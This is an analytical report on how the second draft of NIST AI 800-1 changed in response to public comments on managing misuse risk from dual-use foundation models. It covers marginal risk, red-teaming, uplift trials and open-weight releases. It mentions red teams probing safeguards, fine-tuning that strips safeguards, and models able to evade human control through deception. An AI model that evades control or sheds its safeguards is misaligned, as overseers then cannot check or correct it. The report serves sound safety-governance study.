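# How the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 answered public comments on AI misuse risk

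## The guidance and its two rounds of public comment

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a set of voluntary US government guidelines for companies that build large AI models. It addresses deliberate harm, such as using a model to help develop a biological weapon, attack computer networks, or produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (US AISI) published a first draft in July 2024, took public comments, and published a much longer second draft in January 2025.

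US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. NIST had already written a general AI Risk Management Framework. NIST AI 800-1 covers one part of that subject, the misuse of one class of model. US AISI was new. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced its leadership in February 2024, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), less than six months before the first draft came out.

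### The mandate and the terms

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines to help AI developers run red-teaming tests, in which a group plays the attacker and looks for flaws in a system. The work was to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. US AISI cites this passage as its authority in both drafts. NIST released the first draft on the deadline, 26 July 2024, along with final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards.

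The guidelines are not binding. US AISI added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft, which clarified their status but did not change it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had already described the first draft as voluntary best practices in September 2024. The order might have given the guidelines some force, however. In section 4.2, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing these models, including their results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1. A company that ignored the guidelines as advice could therefore still have had to report the results of tests based on them. That possibility ended when President Trump revoked the order, five days after the second draft appeared. By then US AISI had a further basis for its work, a presidential national security memorandum of 24 October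 2024, which it cites in the second draft.

Both drafts take their definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

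The first draft defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. In the second draft, US AISI added a sentence, borrowed from NIST's general framework, that defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. The definition excludes accidents and many smaller, specialised models, although US AISI acknowledges that people can misuse those models too.

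The term "open-weight model" recurs throughout the dispute over the drafts. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and an open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access through an online interface can watch for abuse and cut off a user. US AISI notes in both drafts that once the weights are public, the options for withdrawing the model or preventing its further modification are severely limited.

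### Seven objectives, four layers

The two drafts share a skeleton of seven objectives, though US AISI reworded all of the titles at least slightly. In plain words, a developer should:

1. work out, before building a model, who might misuse it and how;
2. plan how to manage that risk, with the time and money it will take;
3. protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, where a leak would be dangerous;
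4. measure the risk by testing the model;
5. put safeguards in place before release, and choose how to release the model in light of the risk that remains;
6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it;
7. disclose how it manages misuse risk.

Each objective is an outcome to aim for, and the practices listed under it are suggested ways of achieving it. A company may replace a practice with another that suits it better. Each practice comes with recommendations, which are the details that often determine whether it works, and documentation, which is a record that would let outsiders or the company's own staff see whether and how the company carried it out. A company that uses a substitute can keep a similar record, with its reasons for thinking that the substitute works at least as well. The first draft contains 21 practices and the second 20.

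The fourth objective in the second draft is to measure risk by assessing the capabilities that bear on the kinds of misuse already identified, using methods that cover social as well as technical factors, and to avoid causing harm in the process. Harm is a concern because a fully realistic test might involve, for example, making a dangerous substance.

In the first of the next two practices, the developer tests what the model can do. US AISI gives eight recommendations for this, several of which form a procedure. The developer should start with cheap, automated tests on tasks related to the harm in question. If the model fails them, that is some indication that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes or the result is unclear, the developer should move to slower, more precise tests. Testers should try to get the model's best performance by adjusting the prompts, connecting it to other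 software or training it further, because an attacker would do the same. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. The developer should also check that the test questions did not appear in the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

The second practice is to test whether a red team can get past the model's safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse. The team should have a defined goal, enough resources, and at least as much information about the model as a real attacker would have. US AISI also recommends considering each level of access, from a restricted online interface up to the weights, and finding the lowest level at which the team succeeds. For an open-weight model, the level to examine is access to the weights, since every attacker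 has them.

For the capability tests, the developer then records the tasks and results with a representative sample of the data, describes the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and analyses how relevant the tests are to the misuse in question. For the red-teaming, it records who was on the team, what they were trying to do, how much time and access they had, and a summary of how well they did. The analysis of the tests' limits is probably the hardest part to write. US AISI concedes in both drafts that a model may look dangerous in a cheap test and turn out not to be in a realistic one, and that few methods exist for judging safeguards under real conditions.

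### From the first draft to the second

NIST formally opened the first comment round on 8 August 2024 with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In that notice, NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), it set a deadline of 9 September, 45 days after the draft's release. It welcomed comments on anything in the draft and added five optional questions:

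- What practical obstacles would developers meet?
- How could the guidance better reflect the way misuse risk varies with the method of release, and between text, images and audio?
- How could it make better use of real-world monitoring?
- How could companies document their work usefully without giving away confidential information?
- How could it help developers and their partners along the supply chain to work together?

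US AISI was therefore already looking for improvements on release methods and the supply chain before anyone replied to the notice, so it is harder to credit later changes on those two subjects to the commenters alone.

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and accepted new comments until 15 March. It credited feedback from "more than 70 industry, academic, and civil society experts" in its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. This figure appears to count people, not submissions; one submission had five authors.

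Two of the five key updates NIST listed added appendices. One added an appendix on existing approaches to measuring misuse risk, and the other added two that apply the guidelines, one to chemical and biological misuse and one to cyber misuse. These appendices account for most of the document's growth. The main text grew from about 17 pages to about 21, while the chemical and biological appendix alone takes up 16.

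US AISI made the other three updates throughout the text itself. It emphasised marginal risk more, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. It revised the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them in proportion to the risk. It also added material for other organisations in the AI supply chain, including a new section on the roles of eight groups, from cloud computing providers to the general public. The main audience is still the initial developer of a model.

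### Who commented, and what NIST published

The public letters from September 2024 came from a fairly wide range of organizations. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a general business association, both wrote. So did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, represented frontier AI laboratories and drew on its member firms' expertise.

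TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sent comments. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another civil liberties group, commented jointly with the research institute Data & Society. Academics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) also commented. Comments also came from two research non-profits that work on the risks of advanced AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Schuett, Williams and three colleagues wrote GovAI's submission.

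These letters are public largely because their senders posted them. In the August notice, NIST promised to post all relevant comments on regulations.gov and on its own page about the executive order. A copy of NIST's page from at least ten weeks after the deadline (it mentions a publication of 20 November 2024) contains no comments on NIST AI 800-1 and no reply to them. The regulations.gov docket may hold a fuller set. NIST did publish a list of the comments on a related draft about generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, with each submitter's name and the date.

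NIST does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the 2024 comments either. US agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules through public comment, but not when they issue voluntary guidance. So there is no official account of which requests US AISI accepted or rejected, or why. The letters that organisations chose to post may also not be typical of what NIST received.

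### What counts as an answer

Without such an account, the case that the second draft answered a comment has to rest on evidence that someone asked for a particular thing in 2024, that the text changed in that direction between the drafts, and that NIST connected the change to the comments. Readers can check the first two by comparing the letters with the drafts. Evidence for the third is nearly always weaker, because NIST spoke of the feedback as a whole and did not match changes to individual comments in its list of updates.

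The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that the first draft told developers to compare a model with the alternatives available to an attacker but never called this marginal risk, and it asked US AISI to clarify whether that was what it meant. In the second draft, US AISI states that the guidelines apply to the additional or novel risk a model introduces, "i.e., the marginal risk", and recommends assessing that risk against existing tools. NIST then listed marginal risk among its five updates.

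The second draft gave the Forum what it asked for, on a subject where NIST says it made clarifications, but the Forum did not necessarily cause the change. Stanford HAI and TechFreedom also raised marginal risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, had raised it too, in a report on open-weight models dated 30 July 2024, four days after the first draft. US AISI could have taken the term from any of them.

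The connection to public comments is less clear for the chemical, biological and cyber appendices. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), the Federal Register notice for the second round, says the draft contains "changes based on the previous round of public comment" "as well as" the two appendices. On a natural reading, the appendices are separate from the changes based on comments, but NIST's announcement puts them in the same list as the other changes. They may have been US AISI's own idea, commenters may have asked for them, or both.

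Commenters' claims need the same care. The AI Alliance says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", which is evidence of how the coalition saw the second draft, but NIST has not confirmed it. Requests that did not change the text are also hard to interpret, since US AISI may have considered and rejected them, run out of time, or preferred another commenter's opposing request.

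## How the second draft changed risk assessment and release decisions

In September 2024, commenters complained that US AISI had not limited the first draft's treatment of risk to the danger a new model adds to what already exists. They also complained that US AISI had told developers to use methods that nobody had yet worked out.

The AI Alliance and TechFreedom based the first complaint on the July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which recommended monitoring these models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for marginal risk. The risk must be greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private. It must exceed the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or specialised to count as dual-use foundation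 models. It must also go beyond the risk from open-weight models that people can already download.

NTIA designed this test for a government deciding whether to restrict a class of models. It does not fit well when a company is assessing one model, since the first condition means little if the company plans to keep its weights private. The AI Alliance asked US AISI to align with NTIA, but also quoted a looser definition that a company could apply, which is the risk of a new technology relative to the risks of existing ones.

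Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, wanted developers to weigh marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, and argued that the first draft ignored both. This was partly wrong. Jung wrote that the draft mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page, but US AISI had told developers in Practice 2.1 to weigh a model's potential benefits against its misuse risks.

On the second complaint, the AI Alliance pointed out that US AISI had listed seven unsolved problems in one section of the first draft, then made recommendations in the next section that assumed solutions. It wanted US AISI to call for research instead. The trade association SIIA, in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), asked for technical guidance on every practice, and for the label "aspirational" on any practice that had none. Legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado,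 and SIIA worried that a practice no company could carry out might become a legal duty. Abbate and Lekas, who signed the letter, repeated the request in an article for SIIA, where they called for separating what developers can usefully do today from what depends on future research.

### Marginal risk moves into the scope

The first draft already included the idea of marginal risk without naming it, as the Frontier Model Forum had noticed. In Practice 1.2, US AISI told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker work more cheaply, more effectively or on a larger scale than other AI models and digital tools would. Jung conceded that Practices 1.3 and 4.1, where developers compare a new model with existing ones, contained some "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis", but did not mention Practice 1.2, which is a clearer case.

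In the second draft, US AISI added the term "marginal risk" to the scope section, with an endnote citing the NTIA report, and rewrote Practice 1.3 around it. For each threat profile, the developer should now estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm and how much of the risk is marginal, taking into account existing barriers such as the difficulty of getting physical materials. US AISI also added a recommendation that the developer record, where the information is available, how its past predictions compared with what happened once similar models were in use. Over time, these comparisons could show whether its risk assessments are accurate.

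The change in scope probably matters more than the change in Practice 1.3. Comparing a model with other tools used to be one step in an assessment. The guidelines now apply only to marginal risk, so on a plain reading they recommend little for a developer whose model is dangerous but no more so than competing models.

One problem with relying on marginal risk is that the baseline moves. If five models come out one after another and each raises some harm by 10% over the previous level, none adds much alone, but together they raise the harm by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). NTIA had warned against a related mistake, writing that its standard does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. US AISI cited NTIA's report but did not repeat the warning. NTIA also admitted that marginal risk is hard to assess in advance, because most research is on models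 that developers have already released.

Commenters got less of what they asked for on benefits. US AISI dropped the instruction to weigh a model's benefits against its misuse risks and told developers to consider the costs and benefits of the planned mitigations instead. The model's own expected benefits remain in Practice 2.1 only as an example of something that could change how much risk an organisation will tolerate.

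### A worked example: automating 20% of an attack

Appendix E, on cyber misuse, has the only worked calculation of marginal risk in the second draft. US AISI starts from the harm that a type of cyberattack already causes, because estimating the likelihood of each attack would be impractical. This baseline can include direct losses, lost revenue and the cost of defences. Some harms, such as damage to national security, may need a measure other than money.

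Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the average attacker's time. An attack that took ten hours now takes eight, so in a 40-hour week the attacker can attempt five attacks instead of four, or 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk, which is the increase over the baseline, is 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of attack that costs victims $40 million a year, that would be an extra $10 million a year.

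The 20% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that attackers spend all the time they save on more attacks. US AISI says the true figure could be lower, because each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or higher, because faster attacks may attract more attackers.

Saving time, which US AISI calls automation, is also only one way for a model to increase harm. US AISI also lists attainment, meaning more attempts succeed, and accessibility, meaning more people can make them. The draft has no example that combines these effects. If they act independently, they multiply, so 25% more attempts with a 10% higher success rate would bring harm to 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375 times the baseline.

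For rare disasters, US AISI suggests multiplying the event's impact by the increase in its likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%, its marginal risk would be $50 million a year. Nobody has good data on such small probabilities, so US AISI suggests combining independent expert estimates or drawing on past attacks.

### From risk thresholds to mitigations

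The rules for acting on an assessment changed more than the rules for making one, and mostly in one direction.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk (Practice 2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to suitable mitigations |
| Release (Practice 5.3) | If risk is not adequately managed, consider whether to modify, delay or cancel | If risk cannot be adequately managed, consider whether to modify or delay |
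| Development (Appendix B) | If safeguards are insufficient, it may be right to change the plan significantly or not develop the model at all | If safeguards are insufficient, it may be right to change the plan significantly, including by delaying development |
| Unauthorised access (Practice 3.2) | Adjust or halt development until the risk of theft is managed and within the thresholds | Adjust or halt development until the risk of unauthorised access is adequately managed |
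| Red teams (Practice 4.2) | Rely on external experts who are meaningfully independent | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Sharing information (Practice 7.2) | Make sure that recipients are independent and able to hold the developer to account | Share with other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain, as appropriate |

The removal of risk thresholds is the largest of these changes. In the first draft, US AISI told each developer to decide in advance what level of misuse risk it would not accept, and to record it. In the second, the developer lists the capabilities it expects, chooses mitigations for each, and explains why they should be enough. It should consider its "risk tolerances", but no practice calls for recording them as limits. NIST did not mention this change in its list of key updates. The AI Alliance, TechFreedom and SIIA had not asked for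 it, although SIIA complained that an organisation's own risk tolerance is a subjective benchmark.

The removal also changed the meaning of "margin of safety." In the first draft, this was the gap a developer leaves between the estimated risk and the most risk it will tolerate. In the second, it is the gap between the estimated risk and the risk the developer expects in the real world. The new margin allows for error in the estimate but does not set a limit on acceptable risk. One trace of the old rule remains in the records for Practice 5.3, where the developer still notes its basis for concluding that a release was within its risk tolerances.

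Of the possible matches between comments and revisions, Practice 5.3 is the clearest. Jung had quoted the phrase "modified, delayed, or canceled" and objected that many of the risks are inherent in open models, so developers who release their weights could be told to cancel. US AISI then removed "canceled". It also changed the practice's title, which had called for only pursuing deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed, to one that calls for adopting appropriate deployment strategies.

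The edit to Appendix B looks less finished. The relevant table row is still headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the strongest step in the text beside it is now delay. US AISI also expanded the appendix's milder options, such as releasing a model in stages.

The second draft kept the advice to halt development only for developers who rely on secrecy to keep a model from misuse. US AISI still advises them to develop such a model only when the risk of unauthorised access is sufficiently mitigated, and to adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. In the first draft, this advice was part of a separate practice, under which developers compared the predicted risk with their tolerance before building a more capable model. US AISI deleted that practice, leaving the second draft with one fewer, and moved the advice on halting into the practice on security.

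The second draft also slightly shifted the burden of proof in red-teaming. Under the first draft, a developer had to verify that a well-resourced red team had failed before concluding that an attacker was unlikely to succeed. Now it evaluates whether such a team can succeed. The change is small, but the older wording specified what evidence the developer needed before calling a model safe. The weaker wording on independence matters more, and CDT addressed the need for independent experts in its 2025 comments. US AISI did strengthen some other advice on red teams, for example by telling developers to set a measure of success and to consider testing a model both with and without its safeguards.

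The second draft changed both the audience and the purpose of information sharing in Practice 7.2. In the first draft, the purpose was accountability, and recipients were to be free to disclose a developer's failings publicly. The purpose is now to advance the science of AI safety, which other developers can do well, though they have little reason to police one another.

### What the new appendices say about measurement

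The new appendices give SIIA some of the technical guidance it wanted, mainly on identifying threats and testing capabilities. They also partly address the AI Alliance's complaint that the first draft gave no help with developing threat profiles or deciding which to deal with first. In Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, US AISI suggests ranking scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model would contribute, and how likely the model is to get an attacker past a real obstacle.

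US AISI describes several kinds of test, and the more realistic ones tend to cost more. In question tests, the cheapest kind, a developer can ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions and score the answers automatically. Experts can review longer answers, or question the model themselves as an attacker might, and judge whether the advice would work. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. US AISI considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert review as evidence of real-world capability, because they measure what people manage to do.

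A developer that starts with cheap tests can stop there only if the model fails them. US AISI notes in Appendix D that the best models already often match human experts on the easier tasks, which means their developers can no longer rule out misuse risk with these tests alone.

Appendix C separates absolute from relative conclusions. If a model finds and exploits flaws in real software, a developer can draw a fairly direct conclusion about what it could do for an attacker. Hacking puzzles written for competitions are smaller and designed to be solvable, so a score on them is weak evidence by itself, but it is still useful for comparison. If a new model does worse on the puzzles than models already available to the public, that is some evidence that it will not be much better at finding real flaws. An assessment of marginal risk needs this kind of evidence, and a small developer has the resources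 to collect it.

A comparison with another model is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of that model, and US AISI's example in Appendix D goes wrong on this point. In the example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives "sufficient uplift" on a dangerous task. The developer of model B finds that B scores much lower than A on related questions and concludes that B's risk is manageable. This conclusion does not follow, because B could be much less capable than A and still be dangerous. The argument would work if the studies had found that A gave too little help to matter, which may be what US AISI meant.

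US AISI recommends that uplift studies have enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about. Participants' expertise should match that of the attackers being studied, they should have time to learn to use the model, and the two groups should not be able to share information. A laboratory study should last long enough for several attempts at each task. Researchers should also measure more than whether people finish, since a model might help them work faster or get further without helping them finish.

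A trial that meets much of this advice appeared about a year later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, gave each of them four hours of training in using AI models, and then randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers blocked email and messaging and allowed unlimited attempts. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

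Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

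So US AISI was right to recommend several measures, because measuring completion alone would have hidden most of the pattern. The trial also shows how hard it is to have enough participants. Only nine people finished, so the main result is compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The result applies to models from mid-2025, which developers have since surpassed.

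### A weaker draft, or a more realistic one?

These changes could mean that US AISI softened the guidelines under pressure from industry and advocates of open models, or that it accepted that much of the first draft was impossible to carry out.

There is a good deal to be said for the second view. In a new footnote, US AISI concedes that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that the practices may then serve mainly to make progress towards them. This is close to what SIIA wanted, although the footnote does not identify the objectives it means, and no practice carries the label "aspirational". (The first draft had in fact called every objective "aspirational". US AISI changed the word to "target".)

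The trial by Hong and colleagues makes the case against thresholds look stronger than it did in 2024. If a developer had decided not to release a model that more than doubled a novice's chance of completing the work, the trial's main result would not have shown whether the model was over that limit, even after eight weeks with 153 participants. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, so a rule that ties mitigations to capabilities may be easier to follow. The old thresholds were also less strict than they sound, since each company could set its own as high as it liked.

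Poor measurement is a reason to set a threshold cautiously or to state it in words instead of numbers, and the first draft allowed both. Even a lax threshold is useful if a company publishes it before building the model, because outsiders can later check whether the company kept to it. They would find it much harder to check a company's explanation, given afterwards, of why its mitigations were adequate.

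Realism does not explain the other cuts well either. Cancelling a release does not require better science than delaying one, and the first draft only told developers to consider cancelling. A shortage of specialists might justify the looser wording on red teams, since both drafts say that expertise on some of these risks is scarce, but it does not explain why the people who receive a company's risk information no longer need to be independent of the company. US AISI could have made an exception for sensitive material, as it did elsewhere in the same practice, and kept the independence rule for everything else.

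The second draft is more realistic about measuring risk but weaker on what a developer should do when the risk is too high. The comments explain the first change better than the second. Several organisations had asked for help with methods that did not yet exist. But of the AI Alliance, TechFreedom and SIIA, only TechFreedom had singled out the option to cancel, and none had asked US AISI to drop thresholds or independent oversight.

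## Open-weight models and the duties of other organisations

Much of the criticism of the first draft concerned the control a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights. The AI Alliance objected that US AISI, in Objectives 5 and 6, expected developers to monitor a model's use, moderate its behaviour and withdraw access to it after release. A developer cannot do these things to a copy running on someone else's computer. The Alliance also objected that US AISI had addressed almost everything to initial developers, even though other organisations could carry out some of the recommendations more easily.

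### What the critics wanted

The Alliance noted that several organisations may share the work of building a product on an existing model: choosing the model, adapting it with a business's own data, adding safeguards, and deploying and monitoring the result. It also argued that risk depends on how the model is used. In its example, summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising potential terrorist threats are the same technical task, but a mistake matters far more in the second. Because the original developer cannot foresee every use, the Alliance wanted US AISI either to cover the whole supply chain or to ask less of the developer.

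This argument is stronger for accidents and careless deployment than for deliberate misuse, the subject of the guidelines. An honest company that builds on an open-weight model can add filters and monitor its users. But an attacker can download the weights and use the model directly, with no company in between to take over the developer's duties.

SIIA made both complaints too. It thought US AISI had treated models as too uniform, when access ranges from a hosted service to public weights, training data and code. It called Objective 5 extremely difficult for any developer and "even harder (if not impossible)" for an open one. It also said that measuring misuse risk, the subject of Objective 4, depends heavily on who uses a model and how, which deployers often know better than developers.

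Others proposed specific remedies. Mozilla (2024) wrote that the recommendations implied a centrally controlled model. It asked for "gradients of access", a scale from a chat interface to a local download, with the risks set out at each step. TechFreedom (2024), in October comments to the National AI Advisory Committee, asked for separate guidance for open and closed models, or at least a statement of which practices apply to which. Stanford HAI accepted that some advice, such as monitoring an online interface, suits some releases better than others. It asked US AISI to affirm that such advice should not dissuade developers from open release without evidence of marginal risk. The International Center for Law & Economics also warned of harm to open-source development.

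CDT and Data & Society instead proposed extra work for developers of open-weight models. Further training, or fine-tuning, can easily undo a model's safeguards, even when the training data look harmless, so a well-meaning company could remove them by accident. CDT and Data & Society wanted developers to warn deployers about this and give them tools for testing and for reducing risk. They cited the guides and safety tools that Meta had published for its Llama models and Google had published for Gemma. They asked US AISI to list this kind of help in Appendix B as an example of a safeguard.

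The critics overlooked some allowances that US AISI had already made. In the first draft, it told developers to monitor for misuse "where possible", and to consider other ways of spotting malicious behaviour when attackers could run the model themselves. It also told developers that could not reduce access to plan how evidence of misuse would inform their later decisions. US AISI thus acknowledged that its usual advice did not fit open developers, but it gave them little guidance in its place because it did not name any of the other ways of monitoring.

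### The case for more caution

In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI wanted stricter guidelines for dangerous models in general. The document's summary of MIRI's position does not mention open weights, but several of the points apply to them. MIRI asked for concrete "red lines" in AI development and for protocols to quickly withdraw a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. It also warned that tests can give a false sense of security, and argued that uncertainty often calls for greater caution.

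A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, so it cannot follow a protocol for swift withdrawal. It has to find any serious danger before release, using tests that MIRI considers unreliable. MIRI's reasoning therefore supports a higher standard of evidence for releasing weights than for offering access online, although MIRI does not draw that conclusion in the summary.

A rough calculation shows how much higher the standard for open weights might be. Suppose a dangerous model causes the same amount of harm each week. If the developer offers it through an interface, it takes four weeks to notice the problem and shut the model down. If the weights are public and remain useful to attackers for two years, the harm lasts 104 weeks, or 26 times as long. To keep the expected harm equal, the developer would have to be 26 times less likely to release a dangerous model by mistake,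 with a 0.2% chance of error instead of 5.2%, for example. The comparison is even worse for open weights because, as the evidence on fine-tuning shows, attackers can also remove the safeguards.

The best reply is that a model's marginal risk may not last two years. If someone else releases an equally capable open model after ten weeks, the first one adds little further harm, and the ratio falls from 26 to 2.5. The AI Alliance also argued that open models become safer because outsiders can examine them and find weaknesses, some of which affect closed models too. The case for caution is therefore much stronger for a model well ahead of anything attackers can already download than for one that only matches its competitors.

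### What changed in the text

The changes for open models, one of NIST's five main updates, are scattered through the document.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Title of Objective 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| Loss of control after release (Practice 5.1, now 5.2) | Sharing weights can significantly limit monitoring and response | No warning |
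| Monitoring (Practice 6.1) | Monitor where possible; consider other mechanisms when weights are public | Make a plan that accounts for the deployment strategy; work with others to track incidents |
| Planned responses to misuse (Practice 6.2) | For example, restrict access or strengthen safeguards | For example, strengthen safeguards or add new ones |
| Withdrawing a model in use (Appendix B) | An option if the model displays "significant" misuse risk | An option if the risk is "sufficiently extreme" |
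| Releasing weights (Appendix B) | Consider when it is appropriate to make weights widely available | Consider offering the model through an online interface first |
| Misuse of public weights (Appendix B) | No specific advice | Keep a feedback channel; work with hosting platforms against versions meant to increase misuse |
| Recalling public weights (Appendix B) | Options are severely limited | Options are severely limited |

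The new title of Objective 3 is close to what the AI Alliance requested. The Alliance had asked US AISI to make clear that secrecy matters only for proprietary models, and only when the risk of theft is significant. The new title mainly makes an existing limit easier to notice. US AISI had already restricted the objective in the first draft to cases where preventing theft "is necessary to manage misuse risk", so the practical effect is small.

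The Alliance also recommended that open developers collect reports of problematic outputs. US AISI now recommends a channel for reports of misuse, which is a good match. It also broadened Practice 6.3, which had covered reports from employees and contractors, to include concerns from the public. The Alliance's request for bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, needed no change because the first draft already had a practice on them.

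It is harder to see why US AISI removed the warning from Practice 5.1. The warning stated the same fact the Alliance had used in its objection. US AISI may have cut it because the Alliance thought the first draft discouraged the release of weights. But developers choosing how to release a model need to know what they will lose, whatever they decide.

In the old row of Appendix B, US AISI invited developers to consider when they should make weights public at all. In the second draft, it suggests releasing an interface first and the weights later. SIIA had mentioned staged release as a way to reduce the risks of open models, so this change may also have come from the comments. A developer should still modify or delay a release of weights if it cannot manage the risk, because Practice 5.3 applies to every kind of deployment.

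The main text of the second draft covers open weights less than that of the first. In the first draft, US AISI mentioned the release of weights in four places in Objectives 5 and 6. The second draft does not use the word "weights" in either objective, and most of its specific advice for open developers is in Appendix B. TechFreedom had asked which practices apply to open models, and readers now have to infer this from phrases such as "differences in deployment strategies". US AISI did not adopt Mozilla's scale of access or add the affirmation that Stanford HAI wanted.

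The second draft also did not add the tools and guidance for deployers that CDT and Data & Society had proposed for Appendix B. Both drafts tell developers to publish the steps that downstream companies should take, but neither specifically tells them to warn that fine-tuning may remove the safeguards. US AISI moved away from MIRI's position on withdrawal by raising the threshold for taking a dangerous model out of use. This change also applies to closed models, which their developers can withdraw.

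### Eight groups and what they can do

In the first draft, US AISI said that other parties play important roles but "are not the focus of this document". It made a partial exception for partners such as a cloud company that leads a model's deployment. In the second draft, other parties are still not the "primary focus", but they have their own section, with suggestions for eight groups.

| Group | What US AISI suggests | Most relevant objectives |
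|---|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect weights with physical and cyber security in proportion to the risk | 3 |
| Model hosting platforms, where people share and download models | Set terms of service that reduce misuse; monitor for misuse and report it | 6, 7 |
| Downstream adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own use | All if necessary, especially 5 and 6 |
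| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service, add safeguards to models that people can use directly, and monitor for misuse | 6, 7 |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Test models, help define standards and hold developers to account | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| Academics and external researchers | Develop new safeguards and better ways to measure risk | 1, 4, 5 |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and strengthen society's defences | None named |
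| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models | None named |

This meets much of what SIIA and the AI Alliance had asked for. For open-weight models, hosting platforms are probably the most useful addition, since they may be able to remove a harmful version that the original developer cannot. The entry for deployers is less satisfying. SIIA had stressed that measuring risk depends on how people use a model, yet US AISI directs deployers mainly to the objectives on safeguards and monitoring, and lists measurement among the parts to review "if necessary".

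The section is also much less detailed than the advice to developers. US AISI mostly describes what each group "can" do, and does not give the groups their own practices or records. It does not explain how two organisations should divide a task, or who should act if each assumes the other will. The Alliance had asked for guidance on allocating the work of evaluating risk, but the draft lists contributors without allocating the work among them, and does not shorten the developer's own list of objectives.

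### An illustration: one model, two releases

Suppose a company has built a model that is good at finding software flaws. It could publish the weights, or keep them private and offer the model through an online interface it controls.

Under Objective 3, a company that offers its model only through an interface has to keep the weights secret for as long as the model remains dangerous, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. It shares this work with the cloud provider that stores the weights. A company that plans to publish the weights has to protect them only until release. A leak before then would make the model public before the company had decided to release it, perhaps before it had finished testing. Once the company publishes the weights, this duty ends and does not pass to anyone else.

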